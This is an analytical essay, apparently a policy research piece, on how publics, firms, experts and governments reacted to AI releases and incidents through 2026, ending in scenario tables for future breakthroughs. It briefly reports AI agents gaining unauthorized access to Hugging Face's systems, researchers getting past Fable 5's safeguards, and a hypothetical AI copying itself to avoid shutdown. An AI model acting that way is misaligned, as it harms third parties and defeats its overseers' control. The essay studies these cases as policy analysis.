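The response to R1 took a week to build. Michigan Public (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on the morning of Monday 27 January. The ranking makes the response look larger than the download figures do. Economy Middle East put total downloads from both main app stores at one million on the Friday and 2.6 million by Monday morning, so first place in one store coincided with 1.6 million weekend downloads across both stores and all countries. It also reported a fiftyfold rise in DeepSeek's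 Google Trends score, but that score is relative to a term's own peak and doesn't show how many people were searching.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, closed about 17% lower that day. *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value* (Li_Dan, 2025) called the drop the largest one-day loss of market value for any US-listed company.

The usual explanation is the model's low cost. Fortune (2025) reported DeepSeek's claim that it had spent only $5.6 million developing the model, a tiny sum next to American budgets. If companies could build strong models that cheaply, they might buy fewer chips. Other share prices partly support this explanation. Meta, which spends heavily on chips but doesn't sell them, rose that day. But Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also spend heavily on chips, fell.

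The timing fits the cost explanation poorly. The $5.6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which had been public since December. The figure covered only the rental price of the chips for the final training run, not earlier research or failed experiments. Investors had also been able to try R1 since 20 January, yet Nvidia's shares closed on Friday 24 January slightly above their level before R1's release. Between Friday and Monday, DeepSeek published nothing that changed the estimate of its costs, while its app climbed to the top of the app store.

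Popularity alone should not hurt a chip company, because a popular chatbot needs chips. More likely, the app's success made investors notice a claim about cost that most had missed or doubted. R1's quality also made the claim more important, since a cheap model is a threat only if people want to use it. The fall in Nvidia's shares therefore probably depended on cost, capability and adoption together, and it is impossible to calculate how much of the $600 billion loss each one caused.

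The fall may have been larger because many investors already held AI shares, which had just risen on hopes of higher spending. A trader quoted in Daily Sabah's *Making waves in US, China's DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* described AI shares as "a crowded trade" and DeepSeek as a reason to sell. The week before, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, an enormous data-centre construction programme, and Meta had announced large investments of its own. Analysts at the bank Jefferies thought DeepSeek had punctured the euphoria that followed these announcements.

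DeepSeek's nationality probably mattered more to governments than to users. President Donald Trump called its emergence a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). He is unlikely to have said the same about a free chatbot from California. In addition to the Italian restrictions, several governments, including Australia's, banned DeepSeek from official devices over security concerns.

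Being Chinese was not enough for a model to attract attention abroad. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 and also claimed to match o1. Moonshot did not publish the weights, and few people outside China heard of the model. R1's open weights let foreign researchers and companies test it for themselves, and their praise may have helped bring the public to DeepSeek's app. However, foreign specialists were not equally familiar with the two companies beforehand, so this comparison can't show how much the open weights contributed.

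OpenAI responded before DeepSeek's app reached first place. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, OpenAI's next small reasoning model, and they got it on 31 January. OpenAI may already have planned this, but the timing suggests that a rival able to judge R1 technically didn't need to wait for the download figures. By 2025, unlike in December 2022, every AI company knew that a good free chatbot could attract a huge audience, so a capable free competitor was enough of a warning.

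V3 and R1 were both free, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of free access. The comparison shows that free access and open weights drew little attention until the model could do something most people had not seen before. R1 also had a small advantage in its interface, because it displayed its reasoning, which OpenAI mostly hid, and users posted these passages much as they had once posted ChatGPT's poems. DeepSeek's phone app also came out after V3. Timing may explain some of the difference too, since V3 was released in the last week of December, when it is hard to get noticed, and word of it could have spread over the following month without R1.

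### GPT-5 and an audience that already had ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to everyone with a ChatGPT account, with tighter usage limits for free users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then. If a better model and free access were always enough to cause a reaction like the one in 2022, GPT-5 should have caused a larger one, because those users did not have to sign up.

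ChatGPT's growth did not visibly change after the release of GPT-5. OpenAI announced 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in early August and 800 million in early October. The average gain was about 1.6 million users a day both in the four months before GPT-5 and in the two months after it. These figures are rounded and could hide a difference of tens of millions, and growth might have slowed without GPT-5. A paywall could explain why GPT-4 produced no jump in 2023, but GPT-5 was available to free users.

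ChatGPT had been free for almost three years, so free access had already produced most of the adoption it could. GPT-5 changed the quality of what existing users got. Free users had barely had access to OpenAI's reasoning models, and GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it. Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of ChatGPT Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. At least 93% of free users still didn't use the most capable part of the product on any one day, perhaps because they had no question that required it.

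Users reacted most strongly to the loss of older models. OpenAI removed several from ChatGPT's menu on the day it released GPT-5, including GPT-4o, which some users had come to treat as a companion. Many people complained that GPT-5 was colder, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Altman also admitted that a fault in the automatic switching between models had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent on its first day than it really was.

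Tone and automatic switching are mostly part of the interface under the definitions used here, so an unpopular interface change overshadowed a gain in capability. This also makes GPT-5 limited evidence about the effect of capability. If OpenAI had added GPT-5 and kept the old models available, the reception might have been warmer, though probably also quieter.

Many reviewers described GPT-5 as an incremental improvement. They were comparing it with the models OpenAI had released in the previous year and with Altman's promise of something like a PhD-level expert in every field. A free user who had only ever used GPT-4o saw a bigger change than a reviewer who had paid for o3, the best of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Because OpenAI had released the gains since GPT-4 in small, frequent steps, GPT-5 held few surprises for people who had followed each release.

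No government treated GPT-5 as an emergency. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply five days before its release, so officials in Brussels already had a procedure for the new model. Google, Anthropic and other rivals were already selling comparable models, so they had no need to change course.

### Who could use Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use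 it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Only participants could use the model, and everyone else was excluded however much they were willing to pay. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits, so many of them could use it at no cost at first. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, which would bring the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

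On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released two versions of a new model of the same class. Claude Mythos 5 went to the existing partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that send requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version.

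Fable 5 was on general sale but was not free. Anthropic's launch post listed the API and four paid plans (Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise), but not the free plan. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from most subscriptions after two weeks and charge for use, because it expected more demand than its computers could meet. As with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, a small group had the capability before the public did, but the paywall made Fable 5 more like GPT-4 in March 2023.

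### What governments did at each step

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the model's risks and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary in Notice & Comment, counts five banks at the meeting.

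Mythos Preview had no public chat window, free access or viral adoption, so capability accounts for most of the reaction to it, specifically a capability that officials believed to be dangerous. OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 through its API had drawn no similar reaction. Bankers only had to believe that someone with a model like Mythos Preview could break into their systems, and a warning from the Treasury was credible even if they had not tried the model or seen it become popular.

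The speed of the meeting makes the alarm seem slightly greater than it was. Hassett and Bloomberg's sources said that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with officials before the announcement, so the government had more than one day to prepare. Anthropic benefits when people believe that its models are powerful, so its description of them calls for caution, but not all outside experts dismissed it as marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison, the software developer who had earlier written about ChatGPT's origins, called the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

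On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release, the president signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. Counting back from that post, the work would have begun in late April, shortly after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Mythos therefore likely influenced the order, but the account comes from Anthropic, which would like credit for good relations with the government.

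The harshest response came on 12 June, three days after the public got access. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

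Public access clearly made a difference. The government had known about models of this class for at least two months and had let selected companies use them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Such a report matters much more for a model that anyone can buy than for one limited to screened partners. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which only the partners had, so officials were not responding to public access alone.

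Anthropic disputed that the report showed any special capability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that weaker models had reproduced the results in its tests. If Anthropic was right, the government had reacted to the reputation that Anthropic itself had largely created for Mythos in April, and a less famous model with the same weakness might have stayed on sale.

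Before the order, administration officials had also tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Someone who already opposed a release needs less evidence to block it afterwards. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests that concern about the models' abilities played a real part.

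The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic improved its filter, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The interruption lasted 19 days, somewhat shorter than Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023. Unlike the Italian privacy regulator, the American government acted because of what the model might help an attacker do, and it did so before Fable 5 had time to become popular.

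Adoption is harder to judge. Anthropic complained in its statement that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The phrase is unlikely to mean people who had used Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days and wasn't on the list of free products. It may count everyone who could have reached the model through a subscription or another company's software. Anthropic also acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, while officials feared that same week that the model refused too few requests.

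Anthropic has since kept the two kinds of access separate. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security and life-science organisations that is the same as the public Fable 5.2 apart from its safeguards. Pairs like this could help isolate the effect of access on governments, because both models have the same underlying capability. They can't isolate that effect on the public, because people would be comparing a product they can buy with one they have only read about.

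### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The AI tools available to the public and their prices did not change that month. As with the Bing incidents, most people could only read about the breach, but this time a third party was actually harmed.

Members of the House of Representatives responded within days. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published on 23 July, describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Legislators rarely write a bill from scratch in a week, so its sponsors had probably been working on the idea already. A different bill on the safety of the most advanced models dates from June, before the breach.

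OpenAI slowed its work after the breach, whereas Google had sped up its own with a "code red" after ChatGPT. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Companies had seen in ChatGPT an opportunity they might miss, but the breach exposed a liability that OpenAI already had. The pause was also partly a response to the planned release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered more dangerous than its earlier models.

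Most of the political activity came in September. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). By mid-September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to forbid the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

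The next day, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Altman had talked mostly about future models at the 2023 hearing, but in 2026 the senators wanted him to answer for something that had already happened.

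Congress is usually in recess in August, and more detailed reports on the breach came out late that month, which may partly explain the two-month gap between the breach and this activity. But other events had also intervened. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a Semafor report in which people close to the negotiations said that one bipartisan safety bill owed more to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who feared that AI was getting out of control, than to the breach. The heads of AI companies were also calling for slower development. An election was weeks away, and politicians had noticed that voters disliked data centres.

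At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would have internal and external auditors assess their safety. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The accord followed a breach, a resignation and the companies' own warnings, but it is unclear from the accord which of these mattered most.

### Public opinion in the autumn of 2026

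Several polls asked Americans about AI that autumn.

| Poll | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | 66% want more regulation, 12% want less |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, likely voters in Georgia | 7–15 October 2026 | Nearly 70% want the government to do more to regulate AI |
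| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Autumn 2026 | 57% think AI is bad for society, 42% think it is good |

Only one of these polls has a comparable earlier figure, so the numbers are weaker evidence of a strong reaction to the breach than they appear. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for more regulation was six points higher than in December 2025. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of around four points. The rise is probably real, but it is small next to the 60% who wanted more regulation before the breach, Mythos and Astra.

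The ABC poll provides a better hint that the breach mattered. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. Job losses had been the leading worry in many earlier surveys. But people had also heard about hacking from Anthropic's announcement in April and from ordinary cybercrime, and there are no earlier results for the same question.

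Navigator found majority support for more AI regulation even among the heaviest users of AI. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a Georgia Republican who jokingly called ChatGPT her boyfriend wanted both the companies and the government held accountable. Using ChatGPT may still have made people less inclined to want limits on AI, as it did in the British experiment, but evidently not enough to make regular users oppose regulation.

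The age pattern had also reversed since January 2023, when the oldest Americans were the most negative. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions were different, so the wording may explain part of the contrast. But young adults are among the most frequent users of chatbots, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their greater pessimism. They may be thinking about jobs and schools, where other people's use of AI affects them.

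Political disagreement over AI remained smaller than on most subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats in the Georgia and Navigator polls wanted more regulation.

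Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two issues, so it counted voters who were angry about electricity bills together with those who feared rogue agents. The rest of the evidence suggests that local issues were a large part of voters' concern. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and Georgians who opposed new ones mainly mentioned the environment, water, electricity and the lives of people nearby.

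The election has not yet settled what Congress will do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited press reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that in early December a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive and chip exports to China was adding to the pressure for legislation. Anything Congress passes in 2027 will be even harder to trace to the events of July.

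### GPT-6 Astra in the same months

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to selected organisations and then to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and developers. OpenAI judged it the first of its models to reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules, and the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. Astra thus had a large gain in capability and a familiar interface, but initially no free access.

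The gain was uneven. In tests that Anthropic published, Astra beat Anthropic's own Fable 5.1 on a demanding set of programming tasks, 42.8% to 32.4%, but trailed it on a set of office tasks, 52.0% to 61.5%. Anthropic had no reason to flatter a rival, so the programming result is probably fair to Astra. Users' impressions of the new model would have depended heavily on what they used it for.

Dates and people's stated reasons help separate reactions to Astra from reactions to the breach. The House bill and OpenAI's pause in training came before Astra's release. The senators' letters, the lawsuit and the September hearing all concerned Hugging Face, even though Astra was newer and more capable. Politicians evidently found it easier to organise a hearing about an incident with a victim than about a benchmark.

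The breach may also have changed how people responded to Astra. Without it, OpenAI might have released the model earlier or with fewer restrictions, and the same capabilities might have seemed exciting rather than threatening. The polls all took place after Astra's release began, so they cannot separate the breach's effect on public opinion from the release's effect.

### Five outcomes in seven cases

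The table lists the reaction in each case as far as it can be separated from other events.

| Case | Adoption | Public attention and attitudes | Rival firms | Expert opinion | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Small outside China | Little | No visible change | Specialists impressed | None prominent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | First in the US app store within a week | Sudden and worldwide | OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model | More belief in low-cost training | Restrictions in Italy and on official devices elsewhere |
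| GPT-5 | No visible change in growth | Complaints about tone and lost models | No emergency response | Often disappointed | None prominent |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Through the news only | Several joined as partners | Some judged the danger credible | Briefing for banks the same day |
| Fable 5 | Paying customers, number unclear | Complaints about refusals | Joint work on standards for safeguards | Unclear | Export controls after three days |
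| Hugging Face breach | Not applicable | More fear of hacking, probably | OpenAI paused some training | Unclear | Bills, a hearing and demands for information |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Inseparable from the breach | Unclear | Unclear | Inseparable from the breach |

In 2023, officials were most likely to notice a chatbot if it was popular, but by 2026 government action no longer depended on how many people used a model. GPT-5 reached more people in its first week than any other model in the table, and governments did almost nothing, but the heads of the largest American banks went to the Treasury because of a model that about 50 organisations could use.

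ChatGPT is part of the reason for the change. The offices that tested Anthropic's safeguards and the officials who briefed the banks worked in a government that had been thinking about AI for three years. Mythos Preview is therefore poor evidence that the same announcement would have had the same effect in 2022, when few politicians had used a language model. It shows the effect capability alone can have when the people who must respond already know what such models are.

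## Predicting the response to a future breakthrough

Some people who work on AI safety expect that after the next breakthrough, politicians will listen to them and companies will accept limits they reject today. Anyone planning for this has to specify what will cause the reaction. If greater capability is enough, a group that wants a new law should have a draft ready before a laboratory's next announcement. If people react only to what they can use, the announcement will get little attention and the group should prepare for a public launch. If governments wait until someone gets hurt, even a successful launch won't help the group pass its law.

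A wrong guess matters because political attention is brief. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a *policy window* opens when officials have noticed a problem, a solution is ready and the political climate is favourable. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the window after a disaster lasts about as long as the public and the press keep paying attention.

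### Four expectations about what moves people

**Capability.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, argued that no advance in AI will be impressive enough to make everyone take its risks seriously, though many people assume one will be. Katja Grace (2021), who also led the AI Impacts surveys, summarises his argument and disputes it. Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned calm reacted only 10% of the time. He thought a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that no advance in AI would give people that assurance.

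Grace replied that even fires rarely work this way. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people stayed in the room while an actual alarm rang. She thinks concern usually grows through evidence, discussion and a few people who risk embarrassment early. Several countries banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, after an American scientific report in 1976, but small groups had already been worried enough to investigate.

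How much a new capability alarms someone also depends on what they believed before. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its author, on first seeing a computer talk, felt certain that AI would surpass humans within their lifetime, and credits this to years of earlier thinking about what such a sign would mean. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study that asked sceptics how they would respond if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but that is probably too small a change to affect what they support.

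Altman and Leike attributed ChatGPT's success to its accessibility, and Kingdon's theory gives some support to the idea that accessibility also explains the political response. Kingdon listed a policymaker's personal experience among the things that can push a problem onto the agenda. People normally have such experiences at different times, so these experiences rarely cause a sudden change in policy. ChatGPT was unusual because millions of people had a similar experience within weeks.

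**Harm.** A *warning shot* is an incident that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments find it easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than to a prediction. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said his support for much stronger regulation would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

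Political scientists study a similar idea under the name *focusing event*. Thomas Birkland defines a potential focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm falls on a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because the opposing sides fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. *During Disaster*, by DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues, cites evidence that a single event rarely opens a policy window and that a build-up of similar experiences more often does.

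Soares (2022) points out in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that governments still did too little after Covid to prevent the next pandemic. Covid counts against the expectation that harm moves governments to act, because few incidents will do as much damage.

**Experts and officials.** Grace suggests that a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking resembles a fire alarm more closely than AlphaGo's defeat of the best human Go players did. When a respected person takes responsibility for the judgement, others can act on it without seeming foolish. People also leave buildings because an institution tells them to. On this view, a planner should focus more on whom ministers will consult than on public opinion.

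The experts who advise officials may have interests of their own. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats ChatGPT as a focusing event that helped concentrate power in large technology companies. A future breakthrough could therefore open a policy window that its makers are best placed to use.

### A system used only inside its laboratory

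Suppose a company builds a system that does most of its research and lets only its own staff use it. If nobody outside knows about the system, the lack of a reaction can't show which expectation is right, so the table assumes that credible reports get out. Outsiders can't use the system, so adoption outside the company is zero whichever expectation is right. Each column in this table and the later ones gives the prediction of one expectation taken alone, although several could be partly right.

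| | Capability | Use | Harm | Experts and officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Worries once the reports look credible | Mostly indifferent | Mostly indifferent | Follows well-known experts |
| Rival firms | Hurry to match the system | Wait for a product | Carry on | Act on their own researchers' advice |
| Expert opinion | Forecasts shorten across the field | Only people with access change their minds | Changes little | Insiders change first, then persuade others |
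| Government | Demands information | Waits for a demonstration | Does nothing | Acts after private briefings |
| Evidence against | People believe the reports and stay calm | Officials act on written reports alone | New rules arrive before any accident | Alarmed experts brief ministers, who do nothing |

In late 2022, GPT-4 had already impressed Bill Gates but had not been released, and no government responded to it. This fits the expectation that governments respond to use better than the expectation that they respond to capability. It is weak evidence, because OpenAI had published nothing about the model and most officials could not have known about it.

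### A system for selected organisations

With a restricted release, everyone learns what the system can do but only chosen partners can try it.

| | Capability | Use | Harm | Experts and officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Many outsiders ask for access | Little demand beyond the partners | Demand from organisations that fear attack | Officials influence who gets access |
| Public | Worries because of the news | Soon loses interest | Worries only if the skill is dangerous | Follows the testers' verdict |
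| Rival firms | Try to match the model | Offer something people can try | Add safeguards | Consult officials before a release |
| Expert opinion | Changes with the published results | Changes most among partners | Shifts towards misuse | Follows a few trusted testers |
| Government | Reacts to any large gain | Reacts little | Reacts only to a dangerous skill | Acts quickly if already briefed |
| Evidence against | A huge but harmless gain leaves governments calm | People without access react as much as partners | Ministers hold emergency meetings about a harmless skill | Officials act only after a public outcry |

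The response to Claude Mythos Preview is evidence that governments can act before a model is in use, since officials warned the banks on the day of the announcement. But this case can't show whether officials reacted to the model's capability or to the prospect of harm. Mythos was good at finding security flaws, which suggested future harm to a particular community, and Birkland's definition includes events that suggest such harm.

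A better test would be a restricted model with an equally large gain in a harmless skill, such as pure mathematics. If finance ministers ignored that model, the reaction to Mythos would look more like fear of an attack than alarm at capability in general.

### A system free to everyone

This is the closest scenario to ChatGPT, but the predictions now depend on whether the product feels new to people who already use chatbots.

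| | Capability | Use | Harm | Experts and officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Rises with the size of the gain | Jumps only if the experience is new | Grows until something goes wrong | No clear prediction |
| Public | Impressed and uneasy | Users like it, and others hear from them | Calm at first | Divided if experts are |
| Rival firms | Improve their models | Copy the product | Launch quickly, retreat after an accident | Rely on technical tests more than user numbers |
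| Expert opinion | Forecasts shorten | Changes after personal use | Changes little | Changes before launch, through early access |
| Government | Acts soon after the launch | Acts once use is widespread | Waits for an incident | Acts on test results, perhaps before launch |
| Evidence against | A large gain changes nothing | A popular new kind of product leaves attitudes and policy unchanged | Governments restrict it before any harm | Officials ignore the tests and cite user numbers |

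The quiet response to GPT-5 fits the expectation about use, because its users already had ChatGPT. It is only weak evidence against the capability explanation, because the gain in capability was moderate.

### A system first known through a harmful incident

Here people learn what a system can do from the damage it causes.

| | Capability | Use | Harm | Experts and officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
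| Adoption | Some people seek the system out | Familiar chatbots lose few users | Similar products lose users | Depends on official advice |
| Public | Fears the skill it showed | Mostly unmoved without personal experience | Fear grows with the damage | Accepts the experts' explanation |
| Rival firms | Speed up | Carry on | Pause or add controls | Do what officials ask |
| Expert opinion | Changes if the skill was unexpected | Changes little without access | Gives more weight to danger | Depends on agreement about the cause |
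| Government | Regulates the most capable models | Reacts little | Passes a law in proportion to the damage | Uses a plan that officials already had |
| Evidence against | A brilliant attack with little damage goes unnoticed | People who never used it demand action | Severe damage leads to no new rules | A law passes while the experts still disagree |

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that supports a halt to the development of more general AI, lists eight conditions for an incident to produce an effective response. The incident must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready.

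The post compares two cyberattacks from before AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. The post concludes that disrupting daily life matters more than technical sophistication. Location may explain part of the difference, since American politicians and journalists cared more about shortages at home.

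People may blame AI for an incident and still conclude that they need more of it. After a cyberattack that used AI, for example, a government might spend heavily on AI for defence.

Rival firms might not slow down either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a warning shot may change little. If each company's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with damage D, the expected damage is 0.1D whoever wins. A higher estimate of D therefore gives neither company a reason to let the other go first. If a company thinks its own risk is 10% and its rival's is 20%, winning reduces the expected damage by 0.1D, so its incentive to hurry grows with D. Liability could change this by making the company that causes a disaster pay more than the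 others.

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach doesn't refute the model, because the company was responsible for the breach and faced demands from politicians. A better test would be whether rivals with no part in an incident also paused.

### What may not carry over from 2022

People study ChatGPT because it succeeded, which makes it a biased guide to how people will respond to future breakthroughs. Suppose companies release 20 free chatbots and one becomes famous. Someone who studies only that one may conclude that free chat windows cause excitement, although the other 19 had them too and didn't become famous. Including BlenderBot 3 and Galactica helps correct this bias, but they were prominent enough for journalists to write about their failure. Many other launches probably left almost no record.

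Incident databases can have the same bias. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends automated tools to flag incidents that get too much coverage, such as viral cases that did little harm.

Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because, as he writes in a 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, nobody can know how much attention an event will attract until they see its effects. Researchers can still list events by fixed criteria, such as the number of deaths, and include those that changed nothing. A similar list of AI releases could use a minimum gain on a set of tests as its criterion.

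ChatGPT may also have changed politics less than its fame suggests. *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026), published by the German research centre CAIS (unrelated to the Center for AI Safety), describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer which found that the Parliament's narratives about AI changed little from 2020 to 2024. The Parliament did add duties for developers of foundation models after ChatGPT, but seems to have fitted them into its existing belief that coordinated rules could govern AI. Birkland similarly writes that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but don't create policies by themselves. A safety group can therefore expect a breakthrough to help a proposal that already has supporters more than a completely new one.

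A free chat window was a new experience for the public in 2022, but that novelty is largely gone, with OpenAI claiming 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A better model in the same window may change what people can do without changing how they think about AI.

Politicians' and voters' attitudes toward AI have also changed. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 American government documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, found that they paid minimal attention to focusing events or to signs of social and ethical problems. By September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing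 too fast. When the next breakthrough comes, the public will already have opinions about AI, and the president will oppose slowing it down.

It isn't clear whether this makes a strong reaction more or less likely. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that people may get used to AI incidents if the damage increases gradually. But if policy windows open through accumulated experience, as DeLeo and colleagues suggest, each incident makes the next one more powerful. Both could happen, with the public losing interest while officials gain knowledge and draft laws. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a theory in which a small group controls how people define an issue, and policy stays the same for years until that control breaks down. If that is right, a series of weak responses is little help in predicting the next one.

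A new kind of product could still surprise people the first time they try it. Someone who has used chatbots for years may never have watched a robot cook dinner or let an agent run a small business for a month. If people react mainly to what they have used themselves, planners should watch for the first good product of a new kind more than for the next model.

A robot or an AI agent would probably spread differently from ChatGPT, which people could try within minutes of seeing a friend's screenshot. A robot has to be manufactured and bought, and an agent needs access to its user's accounts. But people would see robots at work without buying one, so other people's use could influence adoption more than it did for a chatbot.

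### Measuring the next case

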